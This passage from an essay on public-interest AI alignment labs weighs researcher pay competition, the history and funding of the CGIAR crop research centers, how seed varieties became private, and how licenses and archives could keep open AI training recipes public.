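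Public labs may even give companies a reason to publish more. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, found that companies do more research when they use the results themselves and less when rivals use them. But according to *Bread Upon the Waters* (2025), outside research that builds on a company's work helps the company keep its employees, leads it to invest more in science and improves its patents. If a public lab tested one of Anthropic's published methods on open models and improved it, for example, Anthropic could use the improvement.

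Open recipes probably displace little alignment research at frontier labs today, mainly because they are too far behind for those labs to use in place of their own work. The risk would grow if public labs caught up. A higher c would be only a partial success, because public training that helps companies do more research counts as complementarity even if they keep all the results secret. A public-interest lab could therefore encourage a great deal of private research while public knowledge stayed the same.

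A funder could start to measure displacement with the method Azoulay and colleagues used. It would score proposals for alignment research, then compare the topics of those that just got funding with those that just missed. If company researchers later published less on the funded topics, that would be a sign of displacement or of greater secrecy. Wallsten discusses a stronger design, in which the funder picks some of the winners at random. A fund the size of the Alignment Project, with about 60 projects, could detect only large effects, so several funders would need to pool their results.

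### When private pay displaces public research

Goolsbee's argument also works in reverse. He argued that government demand for physicists and engineers made them more expensive for companies. In AI, companies have far more money than public labs, and their demand makes researchers more expensive for everyone else.

Suppose a public lab has $10 million a year for staff and each researcher costs $400,000. It can employ 25 researchers, but only 16 if competition from companies raises the cost of each to $600,000. The lab would then lose more than a third of its researchers even though no funder had cut its grant. If it doesn't raise pay, it may leave positions vacant or hire less experienced people, and the quality of its work will suffer.

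How much this matters depends largely on how quickly the supply of researchers can grow. In a model described by David and colleagues, public spending displaces more private research when the public sector employs a larger share of all research staff and when the supply of qualified people responds less to pay. Both conditions seem to hold in frontier post-training, except that companies, rather than the public sector, employ the large share of researchers. Few people have trained a leading model, and most places to learn how are inside companies.

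High pay should eventually attract more people to the field. But universities and public labs do much of the training, so the supply may grow slowly if the people who would have taught new researchers have left. This could eventually hurt companies too, since trained people were the part of public science that helped companies most in the study by Arora and colleagues.

Measuring this kind of displacement would require comparing the public work of people who received large company offers with that of similar people who didn't. Counting departures, such as those from Ai2 to Microsoft in 2026, doesn't measure it, because some researchers keep publishing after they leave. No one seems to have made this comparison for alignment researchers, and the only evidence is accounts from people in the field, such as Lambert's.

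Extra grants only partly solve the problem, because some of the money would raise the pay of people who would have done the work anyway. In the example, the funder would have to increase the lab's budget by 50%, from $10 million to $15 million, just to keep the original 25 researchers.

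## How the Green Revolution research centers were built and run

The fifth premise in the case for public-interest labs is that they can last and keep their work public. The international crop centers behind the Green Revolution are the best precedent. Since the 1960s they have sent breeders around the world free seed from their most promising plants. The centers are still operating, but their funding has become much less secure.

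### From a program in Mexico to an international network

In 1940 the US and Mexican governments asked the Rockefeller Foundation, an American philanthropy, to support research on Mexico's main food crops. The foundation set up its Office of Special Studies there in 1943, according to Byerlee's *The birth of CIMMYT*. The office worked inside Mexico's agriculture ministry, breeding maize, wheat and beans and training Mexican scientists. Norman Borlaug, an American, led the wheat research and later won the Nobel Peace Prize.

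Disease helped make this work international. In the early 1950s stem rust, a fungus, destroyed American and Canadian wheat worth about $3 billion in 2007 dollars, according to *Crop Improvement in the CGIAR as a Global Success Story* (Byerlee and Dubin 2009). The US Department of Agriculture organized trials in seven countries that tested more than 1,000 wheat lines a year for resistance. By the early 1960s the Mexican program was running similar trials across Latin America, the Near East and North Africa. Byerlee and Dubin worked with the wheat program for decades, so they know it well but are not neutral.

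In Byerlee and Dubin's account, the next step was a permanent institute, the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI), which the Rockefeller and Ford Foundations created in the Philippines in 1960. Unlike the office in Mexico, IRRI governed itself. Its first director had worked in the Mexican program. Mexico's president visited the Philippines in 1963 and asked for an institute on the same model, which became CIMMYT, the wheat and maize center, in 1966. Two centers for tropical agriculture followed in 1967, one in Colombia and one in Nigeria.

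The economists Derek Byerlee and John Lynam regard such centers as the main institutional innovation in agricultural foreign aid in the 20th century. A center like IRRI works on one or a few crops for every country that grows them, while a national program works for its own farmers.

The two foundations soon found that they could not pay for even the existing centers indefinitely. In 1971 the World Bank led the creation of CGIAR, originally a loose group of 17 governments, international organizations and foundations that agreed to fund the centers together. Membership was voluntary, the members decided by consensus, and each center kept its own board. Some people doubted from the start that this arrangement would provide stable funding.

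The funders had political aims as well as humanitarian ones. In *Two Blades of Grass*, Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021) describe a belief among rich countries after the Second World War that they had a duty to help newly independent nations develop, and a fear that rural poverty would lead to revolution in Asia and Latin America. Gollin and colleagues doubt it was a coincidence that the United States supported rice research while it was being drawn into a war in Indochina. The funders wanted stable, friendly governments and did not need the research to earn money, so free seed was attractive to them.

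### How one cross reached a hundred countries

A wheat breeder crosses two parent plants, grows their offspring for several generations and keeps the best plants each time. With one harvest a year, this took more than a decade. Borlaug's team grew one generation in Mexico's central highlands and the next in the irrigated valleys of Sonora, in the northwest, which cut the time to five or six years. The two sites had very different climates and day lengths. Plants that did well at both also did well in many other countries.

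Traditional wheat was tall and tended to fall over when farmers used a lot of fertilizer. In the mid-1950s the Mexican program began breeding with short-stem genes that it got, through American breeders, from a Japanese wheat called Norin 10. The resulting semi-dwarf plants put more of their energy into grain and could hold it up. They raised yields by at least 40%, and by much more with heavy fertilizer.

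IRRI did the same for rice. In 1962 its breeders crossed a tall Indonesian variety with a short one from Taiwan to produce IR8, the first high-yielding rice to spread across much of Asia. IRRI also worked on a new scale, making more than 2,500 crosses a year in its early years, while India's entire national rice program made a few dozen. *The Green Revolution at the End of the Twentieth Century* (Evenson and Gollin, 2001) notes that the University of the Philippines also made the cross for an important variety at about the same time.

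The centers shared their plants through nurseries, which are sets of experimental seed that breeders in many places grow and compare. CIMMYT's wheat nurseries work like this:

1. CIMMYT makes crosses (about 8,000 a year in the 1990s), selects promising lines, multiplies the seed and checks it for disease.
2. It sends free sets to breeders in other countries, with different sets for dry, hot or rainy regions.
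3. The breeders plant the seed at their own expense and record yield, height, flowering dates and resistance to disease.
4. They send the data back to CIMMYT, which analyzes the results, publishes them and uses them to choose parents for the next crosses.
5. The breeders keep any line they like. They can release it to farmers as it is or cross it with a local variety.

The full cycle takes four years. Between 1994 and 2000, CIMMYT sent 1.2 million samples to more than 100 countries. On average, it got usable data back from only about half the nurseries.

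CIMMYT left each country to choose and release its own varieties under local names, so governments could regard them as national achievements. Byerlee and Dubin think this helped people trust CIMMYT as an honest broker.

Training was as important as seed. More than 1,360 people from 90 countries took CIMMYT's wheat courses, mainly a six-month field course. They learned to take measurements the same way, so yields from Pakistan could be compared with yields from Argentina. They also got to know one another, and many kept sharing seed and data when their governments were on bad terms.

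In 1963 Borlaug brought semi-dwarf wheat to India, which released two varieties in 1965. From 1966 to 1971, wheat production rose by 121% in India and 65% in Pakistan. Farmers distributed much of the seed themselves, since harvested wheat can be replanted. A study in Pakistan in the 1980s found that about half of farmers first got a new variety from another farmer.

The network's influence lasted into the 1990s. Of the spring bread wheat varieties that developing countries released from 1991 to 1997, 53% came from crosses made at CIMMYT and another 29% had a CIMMYT parent. Small national programs tended to release CIMMYT's lines directly, while stronger ones used them as parents. Rice breeders relied more on one another, partly because tastes in rice vary widely. National programs supplied 70% of the entries in the international rice nurseries, and more than a third of the released varieties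 had a parent from a third country.

### Where free seed was not enough

In the 1960s and 1970s, breeders tried to save time in sub-Saharan Africa by bringing in improved varieties from Asia and Latin America. Governments released many of them, but farmers planted few except wheat. According to Evenson and Gollin, more suitable varieties arrived only in the 1980s, after breeders had begun working with African plants. In the 1970s and 1980s, crop breeding added about 1% a year to farm output in Asia and only a quarter as much in sub-Saharan Africa.

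Hybrid corn had spread across the United States in a similar way. Farmers in Alabama began to plant it about 20 years after farmers in Iowa, because varieties bred for Iowa were no use to them. They had to wait for breeders to develop hybrids for Alabama.

Even in Asia, the first varieties needed much more work. Evenson and Gollin report that the original semi-dwarf rice would have suited only about 35% of India's irrigated and rain-fed rice land. After breeders added resistance to local pests and diseases, the share rose to more than 80%.

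Much of Africa depended on cassava, millet and sorghum, which breeders had barely improved. For wheat and rice, the centers could start from decades of work in North America, Europe and Japan. African programs first had to build up a stock of good local plants, which donated foreign seed could not replace. A shortage of research money doesn't fully explain the results in Africa, because African countries spent at least as much on research as Asian ones, relative to the value of their crops.

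The international system did eventually have successes there. Bean varieties from the center in Colombia reached 5 million households in five countries of eastern and southern Africa, where they covered half the land planted with beans.

### What would have happened without the centers

Evenson and Gollin studied more than 8,000 modern crop varieties that developing countries released between 1965 and 1998, covering 11 crops. The international centers had made the cross for 36% of these varieties, and another 22% had an ancestor from a center. This was a large contribution for the centers' size. They employed only about 4% of the developing world's wheat researchers, for example.

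Evenson and Gollin estimated the value of the varieties by simulating two alternative histories with a model of world food markets. In the first, breeding produced no gains in developing countries after 1965. In the second, the international centers did no breeding, but national programs partly compensated by producing 25 to 50% more varieties than they actually did.

The second case, which matters more for judging the centers, produced a Green Revolution about 60% as large as the real one. In a later version of these estimates, which Byerlee and Dubin cite, cereal prices in 2000 would have been 18 to 21% higher without the international system, and 13 to 15 million more children would have been malnourished.

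Gollin, Hansen and Wingender took a different approach. They first measured how much the yield of each crop rose after its first modern variety became available, compared with crops that breeders had neglected. They then calculated how much each country stood to gain from the crops it was already growing:

$$GR=\sum_k a_k s_k$$

Here s_k is the share of crop k in the country's farm production before the Green Revolution, and a_k is the factor by which modern varieties raised its yield. If modern varieties raised rice yields by 60% and cassava yields by 10%, a country whose production was 80% rice and 20% cassava would have a GR of 1.5, a gain of 50%. With the shares reversed, it would gain only 20%.

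Because these differences came from the crops people had long grown, not from how well a government managed its economy in the 1960s, Gollin and colleagues could use them to estimate the effect on income. The economies of countries that relied heavily on wheat, rice and maize had grown about as fast as others before 1965, but began to grow faster about ten years later. Across 90 developing countries, modern varieties raised food crop yields by an average of 44% by 2010.

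| Alternative history | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| No breeding gains in developing countries (Evenson and Gollin) | Food prices 35 to 66% higher in 1999, and 32 to 42 million more young children in poor health |
| National programs but no international centers (Evenson and Gollin) | A Green Revolution about 60% as large |
| No Green Revolution (Gollin and colleagues) | Income per person in developing countries 51% lower in 2010 |
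| Green Revolution ten years later (Gollin and colleagues) | Income per person in developing countries 17% lower in 2010 |

The 51% figure is a poor estimate of what the centers achieved, because it assumes that nobody else would ever have bred similar crops. Gollin and colleagues call that scenario somewhat implausible and prefer the ten-year delay, which would have cost a total of $83 trillion by 2010, or about a year of world output. But the length of the delay is an educated guess. The rice cross at the University of the Philippines suggests that even without IRRI, some gains might have come less than ten years late, though perhaps not to as many countries.

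Both studies have ties to the centers. CGIAR commissioned the earlier one, and Gollin was on CGIAR's impact assessment panel while working on early drafts of the later one. Neither study estimates the monetary cost of environmental damage. But even if the true effect was a small fraction of $83 trillion, it would far exceed what the centers cost.

Evenson and Gollin also found that the centers' plants led national programs to invest about 15% more in breeding. This is evidence that the two kinds of public research, international and national, complemented each other, since private companies produced less than 5% of the varieties.

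### The critics

Many of the strongest criticisms concern who set the goals. The historian Nick Cullather and the writer Raj Patel both treat the Green Revolution as part of American Cold War policy. Patel stresses that higher yields offered governments a way to calm the countryside without redistributing land. The historian Jonathan Harwood has described public breeding stations in central Europe that served small farmers decades earlier, so planners in the 1960s had another model to follow.

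Some later evidence supports these critics. Breeders eventually began letting poor farmers help choose varieties, which the centers could have done much earlier. In eastern Uttar Pradesh and Nepal, where growing conditions are difficult, the farmers' choices yielded 15 to 17% more.

The gains were also unequal. In their 2003 *Science* article, *Assessing the impact of the green revolution, 1960 to 2000*, Evenson and Gollin concluded that consumers generally gained from cheaper food, but farmers who couldn't cut their costs enough did not. The IAASTD's *Global Report*, an international assessment of farm research, says that by some estimates modern agricultural science has not reached about a third of humanity.

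Vandana Shiva, an Indian activist and author, has made the best-known environmental case against the Green Revolution. Using Punjab as her example, she argues that the new seeds made farmers dependent on irrigation and purchased chemicals, which depleted the region's water and soil. Her argument has some support in the biology, since breeders chose semi-dwarf plants partly because they could use large amounts of fertilizer.

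According to Mantell (2003), Evenson and Gollin replied that it was unclear how poor countries could have fed their growing populations with less harm to the environment. They also argued that without higher yields, farmers would have plowed up more land. Gollin and colleagues later found supporting evidence that countries that gained more from the new varieties used less land for food crops than they otherwise would have.

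An essay published by IATP, an American farm and trade policy group, rejects this kind of reply, denying that the Green Revolution was a primary cause of falling hunger and objecting that correlation does not prove causation. That objection is fair against simple comparisons of harvests and hunger, but weaker against the 2021 study, which compared countries before and after the new varieties arrived and found that infant mortality fell more where the gains were larger.

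Critics also worried that a few modern varieties would replace thousands of traditional ones. The evidence on this is mixed. The average number of traditional varieties in the ancestry of a new spring wheat rose from 24 in 1966 to about 60 in 1997. But a field planted with one such wheat is still less diverse than the mix of local varieties it may have replaced.

The replies are fairly convincing on whether the extra food helped people, but they don't address who should have decided which traits to breed for. Alignment has the same problem, because someone has to decide how a model should behave, as OpenAI's contractors and researchers did for InstructGPT. Publishing a training method lets outsiders see such choices without giving them a role in making them.

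### How the money changed

After the first successes, donors increased their support quickly and let the centers decide how to spend most of it. This unrestricted funding suited breeding, which needs steady work over many years. In 1990 more than 80% of CGIAR's money was unrestricted. By 2006 the share had fallen to about 45%, because donors increasingly paid for specific projects that they could identify as their own and that promised quick results.

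Agriculture's share of foreign aid also fell, from over 20% in 1980 to 4% in 2005. CGIAR meanwhile took on more work on natural resources and policy, and the share of its budget for raising farm productivity fell from 74% in the early 1970s to 34% in 2004–05. CIMMYT's wheat budget halved in real terms between 1980 and 2002, and the center sent out fewer nurseries and trained fewer people.

Stem rust then returned. The resistance that breeders developed in the program's early years lasted about half a century, but the fungus kept evolving and research did not keep up, which Byerlee and Dubin blame partly on the loss of funding. By 2009 a new strain, Ug99, was threatening wheat across the developing world. Maintaining past gains is hard to present as a new project with quick results, and a public AI lab could have the same trouble funding the maintenance of its recipes.

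By the 2020s, some centers depended heavily on a few American donors. CIMMYT had $135.1 million in grants in 2023, including $80.7 million from the United States, according to Agro & Food Processing's *As US Pulls Back, CIMMYT Urges India to Lead Global Food Security*. The Gates Foundation and USAID, the US government's aid agency, together provided more than half the total. India, one of the biggest beneficiaries of CIMMYT's wheat, gave $1.2 million.

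In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled USAID, which had been spending about $150 million a year on agricultural science (Genetic Literacy Project, *With indiscriminate cuts to food programs, the U.S., not nature, is destabilizing*, 2026). CIMMYT's director, Bram Govaerts, said the loss of American funding had left a $60 million gap in the center's budget (Pulitzer Center). Other donors were unlikely to fill such gaps. Britain was reducing its aid budget from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income, and France planned to cut its own by 37% in 2025 (SAIFood, *The Future of CGIAR and Public-Private Partnerships*).

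CGIAR as a whole had expected growth. Its earlier plans for 2025 included a best case of $442 million for its pooled fund, and it hoped to raise $2 billion a year from all sources by 2030 (CGIAR). Instead, CGIAR (2025) set a pooled budget of $221.1 million for 2026, 36% below the $344.0 million it had budgeted for 2025 and 16% below the $264.4 million it expected to spend that year. Donors had also earmarked 46% of the new money for particular programs, although a pooled fund is meant to let the network set its own priorities. The centers receive other money directly, but mostly for projects.

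Individual centers have small financial reserves. The Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT, the successor to the center in Colombia, had revenue of $177 million and spending of $188 million in 2025, according to its *Finances*. Its reserves would last 86 days.

There have been attempts to find steadier funding. A separate trust has built up an endowment, with an initial target of $150 million, to preserve crop collections permanently. In Latin America, the members of a rice breeding network now own and pay for it. Byerlee and Dubin doubt that member funding would work for crops that matter mainly to poor farmers, because it needs members who can pay.

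National programs need support too, because they adapt the centers' work to local conditions. *Agrifood science in transition* (2025), from CGIAR's food policy institute, IFPRI, argues for reviving a service that helped countries strengthen their own research. Africa's experience makes this a sensible priority even when money is short.

### How the centers compare with AI labs

AI research materials are easier to share than seed. A copied dataset can't carry a plant disease and doesn't need to be multiplied in a field first. But a farmer could plant a handful of free wheat and have seed for the neighbors a few seasons later, while every lab that uses a free training recipe has to pay for its own computing power. Poor farmers could use new wheat without much help from an institution, which few individuals could do with a recipe like Tülu 3.

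Open AI research has nothing quite like the nurseries. Labs publish models and others test them, but they rarely try the same set of new techniques on many different models and report the results in a standard form. A public lab could organize this by sending ten alignment datasets to 20 labs with different base models. Each lab would train its model on every dataset, run the same tests and return all the scores, including the bad ones. If each run took as much compute as supervised training for the 8B Tülu 3 model, a lab would need about 1,920 GPU-hours for its ten runs. If only half the labs returned usable results, as with CIMMYT's wheat, the organizers would still learn how each technique worked on ten models.

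Someone also has to adapt each technique, as developers did with DPO and Indian breeders did with semi-dwarf rice. Frontier labs have the staff and compute to adapt almost any of them. The strongest national breeding programs were similarly capable, but they usually sent their results back to the network, while a frontier lab can keep its improved version secret. Universities, small companies and public agencies are more likely to share what they learn, but many would need money and training first. A funder that pays only for a central lab could repeat the mistake of sending finished varieties to Africa.

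The centers' early funders were patient. More than 20 years passed between the start of the Mexican program and the release of its wheat in India. Post-training moves much faster, so funders of AI labs would see results sooner. But the team that produces the recipes still has to stay together through several generations of models, and someone has to maintain the old releases, neither of which project grants support well.

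The largest difference is that the centers faced less commercial competition than a public AI lab would. Private companies bred modern varieties only of hybrid maize, sorghum and millet, and for most other crops the centers had no wealthy commercial rival in the countries they served. They could offer the best breeding material available, which gave national programs a strong reason to join the network and return their data. A public AI lab starts behind companies that spend far more and can hire away its staff. It would be most like the early centers in areas that companies neglect, such as the safety of interacting AI systems, where a small lab could still have the best material to share.

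## What kept plant varieties public, and what made them private

The fifth premise also requires a public lab's work to stay public. American universities gave away their corn lines, much as the international centers gave away wheat and rice. Those lines stayed public, but companies bred better ones from them, kept those private, and now own the parent lines of nearly all US commercial corn.

### How corn became a product

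To make a hybrid, a breeder first pollinates corn plants with their own pollen for several generations. This produces inbred lines, whose plants are nearly identical and rather weak. Crossing unrelated inbred lines gives vigorous offspring, but a farmer who replants the harvest loses part of that vigor. A standard formula in plant breeding gives the yield of the replanted seed:

$$Y_2=Y_1-\frac{Y_1-\bar{Y}_P}{n}$$

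Here Y₁ is the hybrid's yield, Ȳ_P is the average yield of its inbred parents, and n is the number of those parents. If the hybrid yields 100 and the parents average 40, replanted seed from a two-parent hybrid yields 70. With four parents, the usual number until the 1960s, it yields 85.

Early developers expected farmers to make their own hybrid seed, according to DTN Progressive Farmer's *Pioneer Turns 100* (2026). Henry Wallace, an Iowa breeder, decided that only a company could produce enough good seed, and in 1926 he founded the business that became Pioneer. Its first seed cost $10 or $12 a bushel, when ordinary seed cost 50 cents or nothing. Customers who liked the seed had to buy it again the next year. Berlan and Lewontin, who doubted that hybrids deserved credit for the rise in yields, thought these repeat sales were the main reason hybrids attracted companies.

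Universities supplied many of the parent lines of US corn. Lines from the University of Minnesota went into 30.6% of the seed for the 1975 US crop (Troyer and Mikel, 2010, *Minnesota Corn Breeding History*). Iowa State University released the most famous line, B73, in 1972, and companies could use it without paying. It was a parent of about 14% of the seed for 1980, more than any other inbred line in a 1979 survey. The B73 figures come from a patent, *Embryogenic callus and cell suspensions of corn inbred B73*, which covers laboratory cell cultures made from the public line.

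Another patent, *Hybrid corn plants with improved standability*, shows how companies used such lines. The patented hybrid's mother was a version of B73 that anyone could get from Iowa State, and its father was a private line from DeKalb-Pfizer Genetics. A competitor could still use B73 in its own crosses but couldn't sell this combination.

### How the law caught up

Hybrids protected seed companies even without legal rights, because buyers didn't get the parent lines needed to make more of the same seed. Wheat and soybeans lacked this protection, since farmers can replant them with little loss. The Plant Variety Protection Act of 1970 gave breeders of new varieties an exclusive right to sell the seed, originally for 17 years and now for 20 for most crops. The act had two large exceptions, which let farmers save seed for their own fields and let other breeders use a protected variety as a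 parent.

Patents made it possible to close both exceptions. In *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that an engineered bacterium could be patented. The patent office extended this to plants in 1985, and in 2001 the Court confirmed that ordinary seed-grown varieties qualified. From 1996, companies also sold crops with patented traits, such as soybeans that survive a weedkiller. In 2013 the Court ruled against an Indiana farmer who had bought grain to plant, grown such soybeans from it, and replanted his harvest.

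Private breeding grew quickly over the same period. USDA economists estimate that public varieties covered more than two thirds of US soybean land in 1980 and less than a third by the late 1990s. In 1994 Kenneth Frey of Iowa State counted about 1,500 full-time equivalents in private plant breeding and about 700 in state and federal programs. The law can't fully explain this growth, because hybrid corn was already a large private business before 1970 and advances in genetics made private research more attractive.

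Universities' contribution to corn shifted from supplying the seed to supplying ancestors of privately bred lines. Mikel and Dudley traced much of the private breeding stock to seven lines, two from universities (B73 and Missouri's Mo17) and five from companies. B73 still accounted for 11.7% of the ancestry of 305 private lines registered between 2004 and 2008.

New public lines became scarce in some places. In Texas A&M AgriLife's *Texas A&M releases new corn lines for use in commercial hybrids* (2019), the breeder Seth Murray described five lines as the first for commercial hybrids in central and south Texas in more than 20 years. Universities also began to charge for lines. Iowa State University requires a license to buy B117, a descendant of two of its earlier lines, and royalties for commercial use, according to its *Licensed Inbreds*. A public alignment lab short of money could license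 its best datasets on similar terms.

Plant variety protection did benefit the public in one way. A breeder has to deposit seed to get a certificate, and the government gives the line away when protection ends. White, Mikel and colleagues studied 329 formerly protected lines, most of them from four large seed businesses, in *Diversity and heterotic patterns in North American proprietary dent maize germplasm*. A secret AI recipe has no expiry date and its owner has no duty to deposit a copy, so outsiders may never see it, even after it has lost its commercial value.

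### Gene banks and the trust agreements

A gene bank stores seed, regrows it before it dies, and sends samples to breeders. It can't forbid anything, but its samples can show that a supposedly new plant already existed. In 1999 a Colorado businessman, Larry Proctor, patented a yellow bean that he had bred from beans bought in Mexico. CIAT, the international center in Colombia, had similar beans in its collection and challenged the patent. CIAT won, but the last appeal didn't end until 2009, and in the meantime Proctor used the patent against companies importing Mexican beans.

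In 1994 CGIAR's centers placed their seed collections in trust under agreements with the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a UN agency. The centers promised not to claim ownership of the seed or seek intellectual property over it, and to bind recipients to the same terms. FAO could hold the centers to their promise, but recipients were harder to control. In 1998 two Australian agencies withdrew applications for breeders' rights over chickpeas from one of the centers after campaigners objected.

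The trust worked well at its main task of keeping the collections available when the centers might have been tempted to sell them. In 2006 the centers moved the collections under a new treaty. Their 11 gene banks now make 98% of their samples (809,387 of 823,080) available through it, according to FAO's *Report on Implementation and Operations of the Multilateral System* (2025).

### The Plant Treaty's contract

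The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, adopted in 2001, covers 35 food crops and 29 forage species. Anyone who orders seed through its shared system signs the same standard contract and has to use it again when passing the seed on. The Centre for Science and Environment's *Food on the Negotiation Table* calls this a chain that binds every later recipient.

The contract forbids recipients to claim rights that limit access to the seed, or to its "genetic parts or components", in the form received. They may breed something new from the seed and sell it. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–29 November 2025* (2025) describes two payment options. A company that restricts others from using its new product for breeding pays 0.77% of the product's sales. Alternatively, it can pay 0.5% of sales on all its products from that crop, whether or not they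 used the shared seed.

The system has succeeded in moving seed. By August 2025 it had recorded 116,763 contracts and transfers of more than 7 million samples to 189 countries. The number of samples on offer has more than doubled since 2013, to about 2.6 million. Kent Nnadozie, the treaty's secretary, argues in a 2026 article that people should judge it by this daily exchange of seed more than by the outcome of meetings. Nnadozie credits the standard contract with making exchange cheaper and building trust.

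The payments have been tiny. By May 2025 users had paid $824,680 in total, about 2% of the treaty's fund for conservation projects, as FAO's *Benefit-sharing Fund* (2025) shows. One vegetable seed company, Nunhems, had paid 89% of that. Even if every payment had been at the lower rate, the total would represent only

$$\frac{\$824{,}680}{0.005}\approx\$165\text{ million}$$

of seed sales since the system began, while the world's seed companies sell tens of billions of dollars' worth every year. Breeding takes time, so some payments will come later, but governments have supplied 90% of the fund.

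Enforcement is also weak. Either the seed's provider or FAO, acting for the whole system, can take a recipient to arbitration, but FAO relies largely on others to report breaches. IPC for Food Sovereignty, a network of small farmers' groups, complains that nobody can trace seed well enough after the first transfer to know who owes money or who is patenting its traits.

In November 2025 the Swiss seed-saving group ProSpecieRara (2025) and Oxfam asked FAO to act on four patent families, involving five companies, that concern resistance to downy mildew, a plant disease, in lettuce or spinach. According to the patents, the resistance comes from wild plants from the Dutch gene bank, which confirmed that the companies had accepted the treaty's contract. One of the five companies, Nunhems, is the system's largest paying user.

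The dispute depends on the words "in the form received". A company can argue that it changed the material when it bred a wild gene into cultivated lettuce. ProSpecieRara and Oxfam reply that the patents claim a trait the wild plant already had, so the patents could stop another breeder from ordering the same seed and using it for the same purpose.

If they are right, the contract protects the sample while allowing companies to fence off what makes it valuable.

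### The failed talks in Lima

Governments have been trying to fix the payments since 2013. Their latest attempt failed in Lima in November 2025, after 14 meetings of a working group. Developing countries wanted every user to pay a subscription, while many rich countries wanted to keep the option of paying for single samples. Rich countries also wanted more crops in the system, but developing countries were reluctant to add them before receiving much money.

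The most contentious issue was genetic data. A company that finds a useful gene sequence in a public database may never need to order the seed or sign the contract. Developing countries wanted compulsory payments for using such data, and some rich countries said the treaty did not cover the data. On the last evening the chair proposed adopting a revised contract and settling the payment rates at the next session. Many developing countries objected that they had received a complex legal text late, in English only, after days of closed meetings.

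The existing contract therefore stays in force, and the proposal remains on record for the next session, expected in 2027. The treaty is still gaining members. FAO announced that Ukraine deposited its papers in June 2026 to become the 156th.

### The open-source seed pledge

The Open Source Seed Initiative, which breeders and academics launched in Wisconsin in 2014, borrowed its approach from software. Anyone may use its seed for any purpose, including breeding and selling. In return, they promise not to restrict others' use of the seed or anything bred from it, and to pass the same promise on. This promise goes further than the treaty's contract, which lets a company restrict a new variety in exchange for payment.

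The founders first tried to write a binding license, but it was too long and complicated to print on a seed packet. They settled for a short pledge, which courts may not enforce and which depends mostly on the reputation of breeders and seed sellers. More than 500 varieties now carry the pledge, mainly vegetables from small breeders. Large companies can avoid these varieties, so the initiative has protected part of the seed market without changing the rest.

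### What a license can do for an AI recipe

AI labs that release their work openly mostly use permissive licenses. Ai2 released Olmo 3 under Apache 2.0, which lets a company modify the model or code, sell the result and keep its changes secret, as long as it retains the legal notices. Iowa State released the corn line B73 on roughly similar terms.

A share-alike license, also called copyleft, requires anyone who distributes an improved version to offer it on the same terms. It relies on copyright, which covers some parts of a recipe much better than others.

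| Part of the recipe | What a share-alike license can require |
|---|---|
| Code | People who distribute a modified version must publish its code |
| Data written by people | Edited copies must stay open; whether a model trained on them must is unsettled |
| Data written by AI models | Possibly nothing, because US copyright requires a human author |
| Weights | Unsettled, because they may not qualify for copyright |
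| Method | Nothing |

Even for code, the requirement is easy to avoid. The usual software license of this kind, the GPL, applies when somebody distributes a program. A company can improve a public lab's training code and run it on its own machines without distributing it. A stricter version, the AGPL, also covers programs that outsiders use over a network, but customers use the finished model, not the code that trained it.

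Data is becoming harder to protect in this way, because AI models now write most of the examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a lab may have no copyright in synthetic answers to license on share-alike terms. It could ask users to sign a contract instead, as the Plant Treaty does, but the contract wouldn't bind someone who got a copy elsewhere without signing it.

Copyleft can't bind a method, because US copyright law excludes procedures, processes and methods of operation. Anyone who reads about DPO can write new code for it without taking on any obligation. Only a patent could cover the method. A public lab could patent a technique and license it free of charge to companies that share their improvements. The Australian nonprofit CAMBIA tried this idea in 2005 with a tool for engineering plants. But a US patent usually takes about two years to obtain, longer than DPO lasted before developers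 began to drop it. The lab would also have trouble proving that a company had used the technique in a secret training run.

Publishing a method still gives it some protection by making it harder for anyone else to patent, as the CIAT beans did for Mexican growers. But publication doesn't stop a company from keeping an improvement secret, which AI companies can do more easily than seed companies. A seed company has to hand its plants to customers, so competitors can study them, while an AI company that runs its model on its own servers gives customers only the model's answers.

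A stricter license may also defeat its purpose. Suppose ten companies would use a safety dataset under a permissive license, and two of them would publish their improvements anyway. Under a share-alike license, only four would use it, but all four would publish. The public would get twice as many improvements, but six companies would lose a way to make their models safer. For safety data and tests, wide use is probably worth more than the extra improvements. Share-alike terms make more sense for software that companies distribute to customers, where the license has some effect.

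### Restrictions on learning from other models

Public labs also face restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to develop competing models. Ai2 used GPT-4o to write and grade much of the data for Tülu 3, and it warns users that separate terms apply to the parts that came from other companies' models. The ban on competing models is part of a contract with the customer, so it may not bind others who download the dataset later. A cautious company might still avoid the data, which would make the recipe less open in practice than it looks.

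Companies that release open weights have been more permissive. Meta used to forbid developers from using Llama's output to improve other language models. Since Llama 3.1, it has allowed this if the new model's name begins with "Llama", which is why the full name of Ai2's model is Llama 3.1 Tülu 3. DeepSeek's license for R1 expressly permits training other models on R1's output.

Avoiding the restricted models need not lower data quality much, since Llama 3.1 405B graded Tülu 3's preference data about as well as GPT-4o. A closed model may still be much better at writing difficult examples, but a lab that wants its data to remain usable should record which model wrote each answer so that others can remove or replace the doubtful ones.

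Some companies also rely on technical barriers, which, as with hybrid corn, offer protection without a lawsuit. Since o1, OpenAI has hidden its models' full reasoning and shown users a summary, so outsiders can't collect the original to train on.

### Archives that outlive the lab

An open recipe can also disappear if its host removes it or its owner stops paying for storage. Gene banks guard against similar losses by keeping duplicate samples elsewhere. Between February 2021 and February 2025, gene banks and other collections deposited more than 200,000 new samples in the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, a backup store in the Norwegian Arctic.

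Similar places exist for parts of an AI recipe. Software Heritage, a nonprofit archive based in France, preserves source code, and Zenodo, run by the physics laboratory CERN, stores research data. Neither suits a large set of checkpoints. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of a 7B model takes 14 GB, so 500 checkpoints need 7,000 GB. Zenodo normally accepts 50 GB per record, so those checkpoints would need 140 records. Most open recipes sit on Hugging Face, which has no lasting duty to keep them.

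An archive can also lose material when the rights to it are unclear. The Pile, an early open training dataset, included Books3, a set of nearly 200,000 pirated books. In 2023 its host took Books3 down after a complaint from a Danish rights group, which left researchers without a lawful public copy of the full data used to train models on the Pile. EleutherAI, the nonprofit that assembled the Pile, later helped build a replacement from public-domain and openly licensed text. Clearing the rights first limits what a lab can include, but it makes the training recipe much more likely to stay public.

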